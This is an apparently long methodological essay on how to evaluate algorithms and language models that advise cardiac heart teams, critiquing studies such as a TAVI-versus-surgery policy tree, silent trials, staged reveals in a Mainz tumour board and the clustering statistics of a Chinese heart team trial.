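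A single patient's outcome is even weaker evidence of whether the decision was good. If SYNTAX score II 2020's predictions for the 74-year-old in the worked example are accurate, bypass surgery is clearly the better choice for him, yet more than a quarter of patients like him will die within ten years of having it. Counting those deaths as bad decisions would penalise teams that chose the better treatment.

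Outcomes are a fair standard when a trial randomly selects which patients' teams get the algorithm's advice. The two groups of patients are then alike on average, so researchers can compare their outcomes without guessing what would have happened to any individual. Such a trial has to be large and follow patients for years.

### Predicting the outcome under the other treatment

Researchers who can't wait for a trial can fill in the missing outcome with a prediction. *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR*, from December 2025, does this for patients at low to intermediate surgical risk.

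Hartford Hospital in Connecticut had 372 such patients with the necessary CT measurements. Five-year mortality was 12.7% after TAVI and 5.3% after surgery, but the TAVI patients were older and sicker to begin with. To make the groups more alike, the researchers sorted patients into bands by surgical risk score and, within each band, paired surgical patients with the most similar TAVI patients. This left 118 pairs, with mortality of 8.5% after TAVI and 6.8% after surgery. But 17 of the 39 recorded characteristics differed more between the groups after matching than before.

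They then fitted two statistical models, one to the surgical patients and one to the TAVI patients, and used both to predict five-year mortality for all 236 patients. Each patient therefore had two predictions, including one for a procedure they did not have.

Last came the rule, which the researchers call an optimal policy tree. It is a short series of questions that sorts patients into groups and recommends one procedure for each group. An algorithm picks the questions that make this total as small as possible:

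total = sum, over all patients, of predicted mortality under the procedure the tree recommends

The final tree sorts patients into five groups using four measurements: the diameter of the ring that holds the valve, the width of the aorta just above it, the share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and albumin, a blood protein that is often low in frail people. It favours TAVI for patients who are frailer, have weaker hearts or have a wider aorta at that point. A surgeon can read the tree and dispute any branch, which is an advantage over a chatbot.

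According to the models' predictions, following the tree would have cut five-year mortality by 20.3% at Hartford and by 13.3% at a second hospital, St. Vincent's. These figures are from the abstract; the results table has 20.2% and 13.8%. They are relative reductions, equivalent to between 1.5 and 2 percentage points given the actual death rates.

There are good reasons to doubt even that. Only 18 of the 236 patients died, ten after TAVI and eight after surgery, and eight deaths are far too few to learn which kinds of patient do badly after surgery. The researchers also adjusted the data after seeing the outcomes, giving 1.8 times the normal weight to surgical patients who died and TAVI patients who survived, to stop the models from favouring surgery too strongly. They tried several weights and trees and kept the one that performed best on the same patients, provided it also looked clinically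 plausible.

The tree was then scored with the same predictions used to build it, which can produce an apparent benefit where none exists. Suppose every patient's true risk of death is 8% with either procedure, and the prediction for each procedure is two percentage points too high or too low, at random. Each prediction is then either 6% or 10%. Choosing the procedure with the lower prediction gives a predicted risk of 6% for three patients in four and 10% for the fourth, an average of 7%. The average prediction for the procedure that patients actually had is 8%. The rule therefore seems to cut mortality by an eighth, although the choice of procedure makes no difference to any patient's risk. Using a tree with five groups, rather than choosing separately for each patient, reduces this false benefit but may not eliminate it.

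St. Vincent's was supposed to be the independent test, but it had no CT measurements, which make up two of the tree's four. The researchers filled them in from similar patients at Hartford. The models that predicted mortality at St. Vincent's also came from Hartford, so the 13.3% does not show how well the predictions matched the actual deaths at St. Vincent's.

The tree passed a simple check against the actual deaths at Hartford but not at St. Vincent's. If it could identify patients who had received the wrong procedure, it should recommend the other one more often for patients who died than for patients who survived. At Hartford, it recommended the other procedure for 78% of those who died and 48% of the survivors. At St. Vincent's, the figures were 55% and 62%, though with only 40 deaths this could be chance.

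The researchers also estimated the improvement from observed deaths, and got 55% for Hartford and 43% for St. Vincent's. Most of the St. Vincent's gain comes from one group, in which 20 of 165 patients died after TAVI and one of 23 died after surgery. The calculation assumes that the TAVI patients would have died at the lower rate if they had had surgery. That assumption is doubtful because the hospital tended to choose TAVI for its higher-risk patients.

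The approach itself is worth keeping because, unlike expert opinion, it could in principle show that an unconventional recommendation was right. The predictions are more credible when the model was built on data from patients whose treatment was assigned at random, as with SYNTAX score II 2020. A study should also score the rule with models fitted to patients whose data were not used to create the rule.

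### When nobody can know the right answer

In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer call the underlying problem label indeterminacy. It arises when some of the correct answers, or labels, are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose between methods of estimating them. Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

Schoeffer and colleagues use coma after cardiac arrest as their example. Of 2,676 patients at one American hospital, 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. The researchers filled in these missing outcomes in ten ways, some based on past decisions and others on the opinions of 38 experts, and trained a model on each version. The ten models performed similarly on patients whose outcome was known, so those results could not be used to decide which model to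 trust. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%.

Judging whether a heart team has made a good decision is difficult for every patient. The practical response is to choose two or three standards in advance and report the results by each. If the algorithm does better than the team according to an expert panel but worse according to predicted mortality, researchers should report that the study has not shown which is better.

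Equipoise needs a rule of its own. The 2012 study attributed the changes in its team's decisions to patients for whom either PCI or CABG could be appropriate. Scoring such cases against a single "correct" treatment amounts to scoring a coin toss. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients are in equipoise and that an algorithm gets 45 of the other 60 right. It picks one of the two acceptable treatments for each of the 40, and matches the team's choice for half of them:

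| How the study treats equipoise | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the team's choice counts as right | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| Leaves those patients out | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Either treatment counts as right | 85 of 100 (85%) |

The algorithm is the same in all three rows. The middle row is the most informative about its judgment, as long as the study also reports how many patients it excluded. Recommending medicines alone should still count as an error when a patient clearly needs a procedure, whichever procedure that is. Answering "equipoise" when one option is clearly better is a different kind of error from recommending the worse treatment, so the study should count it separately.

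Equipoise is hard to judge consistently. In Beijing, kappa for that category was only 0.16, and one team never used it while another used it for 26 patients. It is probably better to ask each panel member whether PCI would be acceptable for the patient and, separately, whether CABG would. Researchers can then define equipoise as, for example, at least two-thirds of the panel accepting both. They have to set that threshold before anyone sees the algorithm's answers.

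### Whether the team uses the advice well

Once a team sees the algorithm's recommendation, a study can also measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The informative cases are those in which the advice differs from the team's own first decision. They give two rates:

accepting right advice = cases where the team switched to the right answer / cases where the team was wrong and the advice right

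rejecting wrong advice = cases where the team kept its right answer / cases where the team was right and the advice wrong

Imagine 200 patients, none of them in equipoise. The team alone is right about 150 and the algorithm about 160. Both are right about 120 and both are wrong about 10. That leaves 40 patients for whom only the algorithm is right and 30 for whom only the team is. Now compare two ways of presenting the advice:

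| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 30 of 40 (75%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Rejects wrong advice | 12 of 30 (40%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Right in the end | 162 of 200 (81%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

Total accuracy is identical with both displays, but the teams behave differently. With display A, they accept most advice, including most of the bad advice, as they would with automation bias. With display B, they mostly ignore the algorithm, even when it could have helped.

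The difference would matter if the algorithm got worse, perhaps because the hospital began to refer a different kind of patient. Suppose only the team was right about 60 patients, instead of 30, and both the team and the algorithm were right about 90. If the rates stayed the same, teams with display A would be right about 90 + 30 + 24 = 144 patients (72%), fewer than the 150 they get right on their own. Teams with display B would be right about 90 + 16 + 52 = 158 (79%).

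Both rates require a record of what the team thought before it saw the advice. They also require a large study, because only 70 of the 200 patients in this example contribute to them. Errors in the reference standard distort both rates. If the standard is wrong about a patient, a team that sensibly rejected bad advice will appear to have ignored good advice.

### Preferences, time and workload

A recommendation can be medically sound but wrong for the patient. At the London hospital, 17% of patients received a treatment other than the one the team had recommended, most often because of the patient's preference. In the 2012 study, the hospital fully carried out the team's decision for 86% of patients, and refusal of bypass surgery was a leading reason for the exceptions. In Tsang and colleagues' survey of treating cardiologists, however, patient preference was an important factor in only about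 9% of decisions.

A study should record before the meeting what the patient wants, then check whether the recommendation takes it into account. It should also record whether the patient heard about both options when both were reasonable. The share of recommendations that the hospital carries out is a poor substitute, because it also rises if patients feel less able to refuse.

The fair measure of time is the total staff time per patient, including preparation and checking the advice, together with the wait from referral to treatment. Measuring only discussion time can mislead, because an algorithm that shortens the discussion by a minute but needs ten minutes of data entry adds to the workload. There is also little discussion time to save, since the Beijing teams averaged about three to six minutes per case.

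Assessments of decision quality should also cover requests for further tests. In the 2012 and 2016 studies, teams requested them in 22% and 25% of cases, but most of the language-model studies did not offer that option. Advice that leads to more tests might improve the final decision, but the tests cost money and delay treatment.

Taking part in a study also adds to clinicians' work. Tsang and colleagues excluded 125 of their 310 eligible patients because the treating cardiologist had no time for the research interview. Losses on that scale can bias the results if patients differ or decisions are more hurried on busy days.

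## Recording team and algorithm decisions separately in live meetings

A first prospective study records how each member of a heart team votes during ordinary meetings and which facts are available to them. In a silent study, the algorithm runs on each new case, but nobody making the decision sees its output. In a staged reveal, the team records its own decision, then sees the output and may revise the decision. The two designs use almost the same procedure, so a hospital can start with a silent study and add the reveal later.

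### The order of events

1. Enrol consecutive patients. List everyone referred to the team, with a reason for each patient left out.
2. Fix the model version, its settings and the prompt before the first patient. Any later change starts a new phase with its own results.
3. Just before each meeting, save a copy of the data the team is about to see and give the algorithm that copy.
4. Run the algorithm and store its full output with the time, where the team can't open it.
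5. Have each member vote privately, then let the team discuss the case and record its decision, also with the time.
6. In a staged reveal, show the output only now. Record any change to the decision and the reason for it.
7. Record the treatment the patient eventually receives.

Keeping a model constant takes more than recording its name. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested two small language models with a tumour board in Mainz, the cancer equivalent of a heart team. They ran both on an ordinary laptop and listed each model's exact file, how much text it could handle at once, and its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. But they let the random seed, the number that initialises those random choices, vary between runs, so nobody can reproduce an answer exactly. A fixed seed would have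 helped, and running each case several times would have shown how much the answers varied.

Online models are harder to keep constant. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* (Gehrisch, Kirkgöz and colleagues, 2026) used the ordinary ChatGPT website for seven months with memory and web access switched on. Even if each patient gets a new conversation, memory can carry over details from earlier ones. A hospital that has to use an online model should switch such features off and rerun the same few invented cases every week to see whether the answers change. The prompt should also stay the same, because wording alone greatly changed how often GPT-4o agreed with the heart team in *Improving large language models accuracy for aortic stenosis treatment*.

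The saved copy of the data matters most when the team and the algorithm disagree. In Hamburg, GPT-4 and the tumour board disagreed on 12 of 45 patients, and Gehrisch and colleagues traced three of those disagreements to errors or gaps in the referral. One referral listed a high tumour marker that had returned to normal by the time of the meeting. Another wrongly recorded that the cancer had spread. Without the saved data, GPT-4's advice would have looked bad in all three cases. No patient's record included a treatment preference.

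Heart patients' data also change between meetings. *Implementation of an integrated care pathway for severe aortic stenosis* describes 988 patients. The heart team discussed 146 of them (14.8%) again and changed its approach for 85 (8.6%), mostly because of new clinical information, though 32 patients had refused the procedure it first proposed. A researcher who fills in the algorithm's form from the finished record could easily include a scan that wasn't available at the first meeting. The protocol should also specify which meeting counts, so that patients discussed twice don't appear twice in the results.

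### What a silent study can find

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have a blockage that will need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUC was 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen blocked kidney above an unblocked one; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When the researchers ran the model on new patients without showing clinicians its predictions, it flagged every kidney as blocked and its AUC fell to 0.50.

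The team first suspected that the new patients were different, since they were younger and more of their blockages were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. Because the researchers had found this fix by experimenting with the new patients' data, they retrained the model and tested it silently on a second group, where it reached an AUC of 0.91.

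A heart team's algorithm could also fail for mundane reasons, for instance if the laboratory started reporting kidney function in different units. A silent study can detect this before anyone relies on the output. It can also measure accuracy on live cases if there is a reference standard. Other useful measurements are how often inputs are missing or the program gives no usable answer, and how long staff spend preparing each case. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, NHS researchers used the results of a silent phase to choose the X-ray program's settings and prepare its safety documents.

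*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had established. No formal guidelines for such trials existed as of February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

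A silent study cannot measure how an algorithm's advice affects decisions, because the team does not see the advice before deciding. Even excellent results justify only a further study in which the team does see it.

### Multivessel TALENT

The Multivessel TALENT trial compares two stents in patients with disease in all three coronary arteries. *The Utility of the SYNTAX Score II and SYNTAX Score 2020* covers the first 200 consecutive patients whom hospitals screened for it. A central laboratory calculated SYNTAX score II 2020 for each patient, and the researchers compared the result with the treatment given after the local heart team's discussion:

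| | Score: equipoise | Score: CABG better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had PCI | 110 | 48 | 158 |
| Had CABG | 23 | 19 | 42 |
| Total | 133 | 67 | 200 |

The researchers counted PCI in equipoise as a match, which gives 110 + 19 = 129 matches (64.5%). Chance alone would produce 59.6%, so kappa is only 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.29. Always answering "PCI" would have matched 79% of the treatments.

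However, CABG was compatible with the score for the 23 patients in equipoise who had it, and counting them as agreements raises the total to 152 of 200 (76%). The cases worth investigating are the remaining 48 patients, who had PCI although the score favoured CABG.

The table records treatments, not recommendations, so it can't show whether PCI was a mistake for those 48 patients. Some may have refused surgery. The score may also exaggerate the advantage of CABG, because it comes from a trial that used older stents. Five-year mortality after PCI was 13.8% in that trial and 8.1% in its successor, SYNTAX II, which used newer methods and selected patients differently.

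There is also evidence that ignoring the score can lead to more deaths. In the EXCEL trial, there were excess deaths among patients who had PCI although an earlier version of the score favoured CABG. This evidence is stronger than the usual comparison because patients were assigned to PCI or CABG at random, not by a doctor's judgement. But EXCEL's patients had left main disease, which Multivessel TALENT excluded.

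The comparison was also not fully independent. Hospitals calculated the earlier version of the algorithm, SYNTAX score II, and showed it to their heart teams to check whether patients were eligible for PCI. The two versions share the anatomical score and five clinical inputs. The teams therefore saw a closely related result before they decided, which probably pushed their decisions towards the algorithm's. The kappa was low even with this probable influence, but it doesn't measure how far unaided teams agree with the score.

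It is also unclear how often teams overruled the score they saw. By the central laboratory's calculation, even the earlier version favoured CABG for 51 patients, 34 of whom had PCI. But the hospitals' own scores often led to different recommendations from the laboratory's, even though both used the same software, so a team may have followed the score it saw and still be counted as ignoring it. A better study would keep both calculations for every patient and hide every version of the score until the team had decided. If the old score is part of routine care, teams can keep using it, but the study then measures what the new algorithm adds for teams that already use a score.

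### What a staged reveal adds

In Mainz, the tumour board discussed 17 patients as usual, without knowing in advance which cases AI models had processed. After deciding each case, it saw recommendations from Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The board changed one of its own recommendations, adding a follow-up examination after Gemma's output included an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up.

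The advice changed one decision in 17, or 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 29%. If the advice changed only 2% of decisions in the long run, there would still be a 29% chance of at least one change among 17 patients. If the true rate were 20%, there would be a 12% chance of one change or none. For a team that discusses ten patients a week, those rates mean one change every five weeks or two changes every week, and the study is too small to distinguish between them. The study does show that the procedure fits into a working meeting, since the reveal took only a few minutes per case, and that a small model can occasionally identify something specialists have missed.

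The count also depends on a rule set by the ethics committee, which let the board change its decision only if the model raised a point the board had overlooked or misjudged, not simply because it preferred the model's plan. The rule protected patients, but because of it the study can't show how often a board would follow bad advice. Some of the advice may well have been bad, since board members saw a potential hazard in 27% of their ratings of answers from Gemma, the model that caught the missed finding, and in 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss's answers. Several members rated each answer, so these are not percentages of patients.

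Buhr and colleagues estimate that a follow-up study would need 240 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how often the advice improves the recommendation. With 14 changes among 240 patients, the rate would again be about 6%, but the confidence interval would run from roughly 3% to 10%.

*A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, reports a staged reveal using IBM's Watson for Oncology at an Indian cancer centre from 2016 to 2018. The tumour board changed 136 of 1,000 decisions (13.6%), in 55% of those cases because Watson had supplied recent evidence for a newer treatment. Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage". The larger number of patients makes the rate of change more precise, but the study had no independent panel or patient outcomes to show that the new decisions were better.

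They also had no control group. Heart teams that reviewed old cases again changed at least a fifth of their decisions without any algorithm, so reconsidering a case may be enough to change some decisions. Researchers can test this in a staged reveal by asking the team to reconsider a random half of its cases before seeing the algorithm's output, because changes made at that point can't be due to its advice.

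Showing the algorithm's recommendation only after the team has recorded its own decision reduces automation bias, but people who have just agreed on a plan may be reluctant to reopen it. The rate at which teams change their decisions therefore applies only to advice that arrives after a decision. Teams might respond quite differently if they saw the same advice at the start.

### Leaks, missing patients and missing answers

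The team's opinion can leak into the algorithm's input. In Mainz, the input included the referring doctor's comments and question to the board. If a heart team's referral asks "Suitable for TAVI?", a language model can match the team's decision by repeating the hint, since the team will often agree with the referrer. Running the model again without the question would show how much its answer depended on the question. The risk is greater when someone prepares the data after the meeting, as in Hamburg, where researchers also looked up some missing values in the patient's file. Even an honest person who knows the decision may find the facts that support it more relevant. The algorithm's output can also influence the team, so whoever handles the output should not present the case.

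Selective referral is harder to correct. The Multivessel TALENT patients came from screening for a stent trial, so doctors may never have referred people who obviously needed surgery. Agreement on the remaining patients is weak evidence of agreement across an ordinary heart team's caseload. In Hamburg, 45 of the 74 patients screened entered the study. Researchers can at least identify who is missing by logging everyone referred, with their age, diagnosis and eventual treatment where the rules allow.

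Missing answers can distort the results just as much. For seven of the 17 patients in Mainz, gpt-oss asked for further tests and gave no clear treatment recommendation. For the other ten, it agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure. Its agreement is 59% if the seven count as failures and 100% if researchers leave them out. A request for tests may be sensible, so researchers should give it its own category and report crashes and empty answers separately.

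### Serious disagreements and breaking the silence

Some disagreements remain unexplained even after review. Gehrisch and colleagues found no evident cause for five of their 12 disagreements. An interventional cardiologist and a surgeon from outside the team should review every serious disagreement, reading the saved record with the two plans unlabelled. If they disagree, a third specialist can decide. The first two reviewers should also check a random sample of cases in which the team and the algorithm agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. If the reviewers can't settle a case, the study should report it as unresolved rather than as an error by either side.

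This review can wait until the end of the study unless a patient may be in danger. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent use of AI complicates informed consent, because the program may hold information that clinicians could have acted on. In some silent studies, nobody reads the outputs until months later, when it is too late to act on a warning. A safety board that reviews patients in batches, as Multivessel TALENT's did with its first 200, may also be too late to help an individual patient.

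For heart teams, it is safer to have a senior clinician who is independent of both the team and the software's developers check the outputs after the team has recorded its decision but before treatment. The clinician should tell the team if an output points to a fact that the record confirms, that the team appears to have missed and that could lead to serious harm. The neglected CT finding in Mainz might qualify, depending on what it was. A disagreement with the team over PCI or CABG normally would not, because the study is meant to find out whether such advice deserves attention.

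The clinician should ask the team to confirm its choice if predicted mortality is much higher with the chosen treatment and the record contains no reason for choosing it, such as frailty or a refusal of surgery. For example, one patient in Multivessel TALENT had a predicted five-year mortality of 40.7% with PCI and 29.9% with CABG, so the clinician should question an unexplained choice of PCI for such a patient. The protocol should set in advance how large a difference triggers this question, and should do so only for a score that researchers have already tested against patients' outcomes.

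If the clinician has to warn the team, they should share the fact that prompted the warning without revealing the algorithm's recommendation, and log the time and what the team did next. The patient stays in the study, and the analysis uses the decision the team made before the warning.

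## Experiments in which teams review past cases

In live meetings each patient has one team, so two teams may decide differently because their patients differ. Researchers can avoid this problem with past cases by giving the same record to any number of teams, some with an algorithm's advice and some without, and comparing their recommendations. The recommendations cannot harm the patients, who have already been treated.

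Past cases also let researchers choose what the teams see. An expert panel can settle the reference standard before any team starts work. The researchers can include extra patients for whom the algorithm gives bad advice, who may be rare in routine practice but without whom nobody can measure how often teams reject wrong advice. (Overall accuracy on such a set doesn't carry over to ordinary patients unless the analysis reweights the cases.)

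Reviewing past cases is less realistic than making decisions about current patients, because the team can't examine the patient or get results from further tests. Wrong decisions also have no consequences, so teams may take less care or more risks than usual. Good results on past cases are therefore a reason to run a trial with live patients, but they can't replace one.

### A trial of two ways to run a heart team

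The best model for such an experiment is a study that compared two protocols for heart team meetings in China and involved no AI. *Effect of a standardised heart team protocol versus a guideline-based protocol* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan. The researchers assigned 84 specialists from 26 hospitals to 24 teams, 12 for each protocol. They took 480 patients with stable but complex coronary disease from a registry of angiograms made in 2016 and 2017, and divided them into six sets of 80. In each arm, two teams judged each set without knowing what the other had decided, so every patient received four decisions.

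The teams met by video. For each case, members first chose individually among PCI, CABG, equipoise, medicines and further tests. They then discussed the case and voted again, and the majority vote became the team's decision. The teams made 1,920 decisions in 125 meetings between January and October 2022, or about 15 cases per meeting.

The main outcome was how often the two teams in a pair agreed:

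| | Modified protocol | Guideline-based protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Paired teams agreed | 346 of 480 (72.1%) | 316 of 480 (65.8%) |
| Kappa between paired teams | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Inappropriate decisions | 186 of 960 (19.4%) | 317 of 960 (33.0%) |
| Decisions for CABG | 49.5% | 34.5% |

The published P value for the difference in agreement is 0.04, and for inappropriate decisions it is below 0.001. (The published odds ratio for agreement, 1.16, does not match the counts, which give 1.34.)

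Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can attribute these differences to any single feature of the modified arm. Teams in that arm had two surgeons and two interventional cardiologists, while teams in the other arm had one of each, plus a cardiologist who does not perform procedures. Only the modified arm had training, in which the specialists reviewed the main trials and agreed how much weight to give to factors such as age. Their conclusions appeared on screen as footnotes during the meetings. Each team also practised on 25 to 50 cases. The plan also called for surgeons with middling scores on a personality test in the modified arm, which is hard to reconcile with assigning surgeons purely at random.

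The researchers partly credit leaving out the non-interventional cardiologists, whom they considered a source of unstable decisions. Their figures give this little support. In the guideline-based arm, kappa between non-interventional cardiologists in paired teams was 0.38, slightly higher than between surgeons (0.33) or between interventional cardiologists (0.31). The non-interventional cardiologists did change their votes more after discussion, but changing their minds after hearing the evidence doesn't necessarily make them bad team members.

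The drop in inappropriate decisions should also be interpreted cautiously. Ma and colleagues planned to judge appropriateness by American and Chinese criteria, but the final analysis used the 2018 European guidelines and counted a decision as inappropriate if the guidelines placed the recommended treatment in class IIb or III, the two weakest. Those guidelines recommend PCI less strongly than CABG for complex disease. They give PCI only a IIb recommendation for patients with diabetes and three-vessel disease, according to *The Utility of the SYNTAX Score II and SYNTAX Score 2020*. Teams in the modified arm recommended more surgery, so they would probably have scored better on this measure even if they had been no better at judging which treatment suited which patient. The training also covered much of the evidence behind the guidelines, so it partly prepared teams for the measure used to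 assess them.

A trial of an algorithm could easily repeat the mistake of changing several things at once. If one arm gets the advice along with a training day and a tidier case summary, the summary may cause most of the effect. Both arms should have the same kind of team, the same training and the same form, with the algorithm's advice as the only difference.

Agreement between teams would also be a poor main outcome for a trial of an algorithm, because it rises when both teams follow the algorithm, even if the algorithm is wrong.

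### Why 480 decisions count for fewer

Decisions by the same team resemble each other. A team whose surgeon is cautious will be cautious all day, so its eightieth decision adds less information than the first decision of a new team. The design effect is the factor by which a sample must grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of cases per team, or per pair of teams when the outcome is agreement within the pair. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the outcome's total variation that comes from differences between teams (or pairs). It is 0 if decisions by the same team are no more alike than decisions by different teams, and 1 if each team always gives the same answer.

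In the Chinese trial, each pair judged 80 cases. Assuming an ICC of 0.02, the design effect would be 1 + 79 × 0.02 = 2.58, so the 480 paired decisions in each arm would carry as much information as about 186 independent ones (480 / 2.58).

With average agreement of 70%, even an ICC of 0.02 means that most pairs have true agreement rates between about 57% and 83%. The two protocols differed by 6.3 percentage points. With only six pairs in each arm, a difference that large could arise if one arm happened to include a few more pairs who tend to agree.

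The published analysis does not seem to have allowed for this. The methods section describes ordinary chi-squared tests, and a test that treats all the paired decisions as independent gives P = 0.036, which rounds to the published 0.04. With a design effect of 2.58, the P value rises to about 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −3 to 16 points. The published confidence intervals for kappa are impossibly narrow. One runs from 0.51 to 0.51, whereas 480 independent pairs would give about 0.44 to 0.58.

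Using the same patients in both arms recovers some of the lost precision. Easy cases tend to produce agreement under either protocol, so comparing the arms case by case removes part of the noise. If the correlation between the arms was 0.3, for example, the factor falls from 2.58 to 2.28 and the P value to 0.17. But each arm had its own teams, so sharing cases can't remove the differences between teams. Even a perfect correlation would leave a factor of 1.58 and a P value of about 0.10.

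The improvement in agreement may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Its p-value would stay below 0.05 only if the ICC was tiny, about 0.002 assuming no correlation from the shared cases or just under 0.006 assuming a correlation of 0.3. The difference in inappropriate decisions is much stronger statistically and would remain significant even with an ICC of 0.1, but there are doubts about what it measures.

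A simple check would be to compare the two arms within each of the six sets of cases. A sign test would give P = 0.03 if agreement were higher under the modified protocol in all six sets, and P = 0.22 if it were higher in only five.

The trial's planners had calculated the sample size they needed to detect a rise in agreement from 66.3% to 76%. A 90% chance of detecting that rise requires about 450 pairs of decisions per arm if the decisions are independent, so 480 pairs allowed for almost no clustering. With a design effect of 2.58, they would have needed nearly 1,200 pairs per arm.

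Spreading the same work over more teams is usually the better remedy:

| Cases per pair | Pairs per arm | Worth, if ICC is 0.02 | Worth, if ICC is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 186 | 97 |
| 40 | 12 | 270 | 163 |
| 20 | 24 | 348 | 246 |
| 10 | 48 | 407 | 331 |

Every row has 480 paired decisions per arm. Adding cases to the same six pairs helps much less than adding pairs. At an ICC of 0.02, doubling the cases to 160 per pair would raise the effective sample size from 186 to 230, and no number of cases could raise it above 300. But more pairs are harder to recruit, since 48 pairs means 96 heart teams in each arm. Planners therefore have to settle on an intermediate number of pairs, and should estimate the ICC from a pilot instead of guessing it.

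### Same patients, different test results

Two other trials examined whether teams reach the same decision when given different test data. Both enrolled current patients, but the teams worked from images and records, much as they would with past cases.

The SYNTAX III REVOLUTION trial compared CT scans of the coronary arteries with conventional angiograms. *Coronary computed tomography angiography for heart team decision-making* (Collet, Onuma and colleagues) reports on 223 patients with three-vessel or left main disease. One team saw the CT scan and the other the angiogram, and neither saw the other's images. The CT team recommended CABG for 28% of patients and the angiogram team for 26%, and the kappa for agreement between them was 0.82. They chose the same segments of artery to treat in 80% of cases. Adding an estimate of blood flow, calculated from the CT scan, changed the treatment decision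 for 7% of patients. It changed either the decision or the procedural plan for one patient in five, according to *Impact of Fractional Flow Reserve Derived From Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography* (Andreini, Modolo and colleagues, 2019). HeartFlow, which sells the calculation, and the scanner manufacturer GE Healthcare helped fund the trial, according to Imaging Technology News (2018).

These two teams agreed much more closely than the Beijing teams, but they had the help of SYNTAX score II, whose calculator gave a recommendation of CABG only, PCI only or either. Two teams that follow the same calculator will often agree, even if their specialists would not have agreed unaided.

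The planners of the second trial, DECISION QFR, expected lower agreement because they used the 2020 version of the score, which gives predicted risks but no recommendation. Miyata, Asano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Heart Team risk assessment with angiography-derived fractional flow reserve* that this leaves each team to interpret the numbers. Whether a program gives a recommendation or only predicted risks may therefore affect how much teams agree. The two trials can't prove this, because they also differed in their patients, teams and tests.

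DECISION QFR compared two ways to measure whether a narrowing in an artery restricts blood flow. The established one, fractional flow reserve (FFR), requires a wire with a pressure sensor inside the artery. The newer one, quantitative flow ratio (QFR), is calculated from the angiogram. The wire carries a small risk and injured an artery in two of the 260 patients enrolled. Two teams judged each patient, one with FFR and the other with QFR, without knowing which measurement they had. They then saw both measurements and decided again.

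Asano, Tanigaki and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve for Heart Team decision-making*, report these first decisions for 248 patients:

| | QFR team: PCI or equipoise | QFR team: CABG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFR team: PCI or equipoise | 189 | 11 | 200 |
| FFR team: CABG | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 199 | 49 | 248 |

The teams agreed on 227 patients (91.5%, kappa 0.73) and disagreed on 21. They still disagreed on 19 once both had identical data, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from the teams and not from the measurements.

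People tend to stick to a choice they have just made, so the second decisions are an imperfect baseline. The measurements may also have mattered, because the difference between the risk predictions based on QFR and on FFR was larger for patients on whom the teams disagreed. A pilot in which the same teams had identical data from the start provides a cleaner baseline. The teams agreed on 18 of 21 patients (86%, kappa 0.63), no better than in the main trial, although 21 patients are too few for a firm comparison.

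A trial of an algorithm needs a baseline for how often teams disagree without its advice. Suppose two teams disagree about 20% of patients when neither has the advice, and about 26% when one of them does. The advice then accounts for a net increase of six percentage points. Without the baseline, a reader might attribute all the disagreement to the algorithm.

Asano and colleagues also grouped the answers in a way that hid some changes. After seeing the FFR results, the QFR team changed its recommendation for 21 patients. Yet kappa between its first and second decisions was 0.95, which implies that only about four patients switched between CABG and the other categories. The rest moved between "PCI only" and "equipoise", which the trial counted as one category. That grouping makes sense if the main danger is giving a stent to someone who needs surgery, but a study should also publish the ungrouped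 table.

Both teams came from one Tokyo hospital and had presumably learned many of the same habits. The trial gives evidence on how those two teams use QFR, but it can't show how much heart teams in general would vary, and enrolling more patients wouldn't have changed that.

### Cardiologists with a language model

The AMIE trial is the closest existing experiment to a test of language-model advice in a heart team. AMIE is a Google research system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with web search and a step in which it criticises its own draft. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues tested it on the records of 107 consecutive patients at a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. The task was to diagnose suspected genetic disease of the heart muscle and plan care, not to choose between surgery and a catheter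 procedure.

Nine general cardiologists took part. Two of them assessed each patient separately, and chance decided which one could read AMIE's assessment and question it in a chat window. One of three specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which. The results were:

| | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist preferred this assessment | 50 (46.7%) | 35 (32.7%) |
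| Clinically significant error | 14 (13.1%) | 26 (24.3%) |
| Important content missing | 19 (17.8%) | 40 (37.4%) |

The other 22 comparisons were ties.

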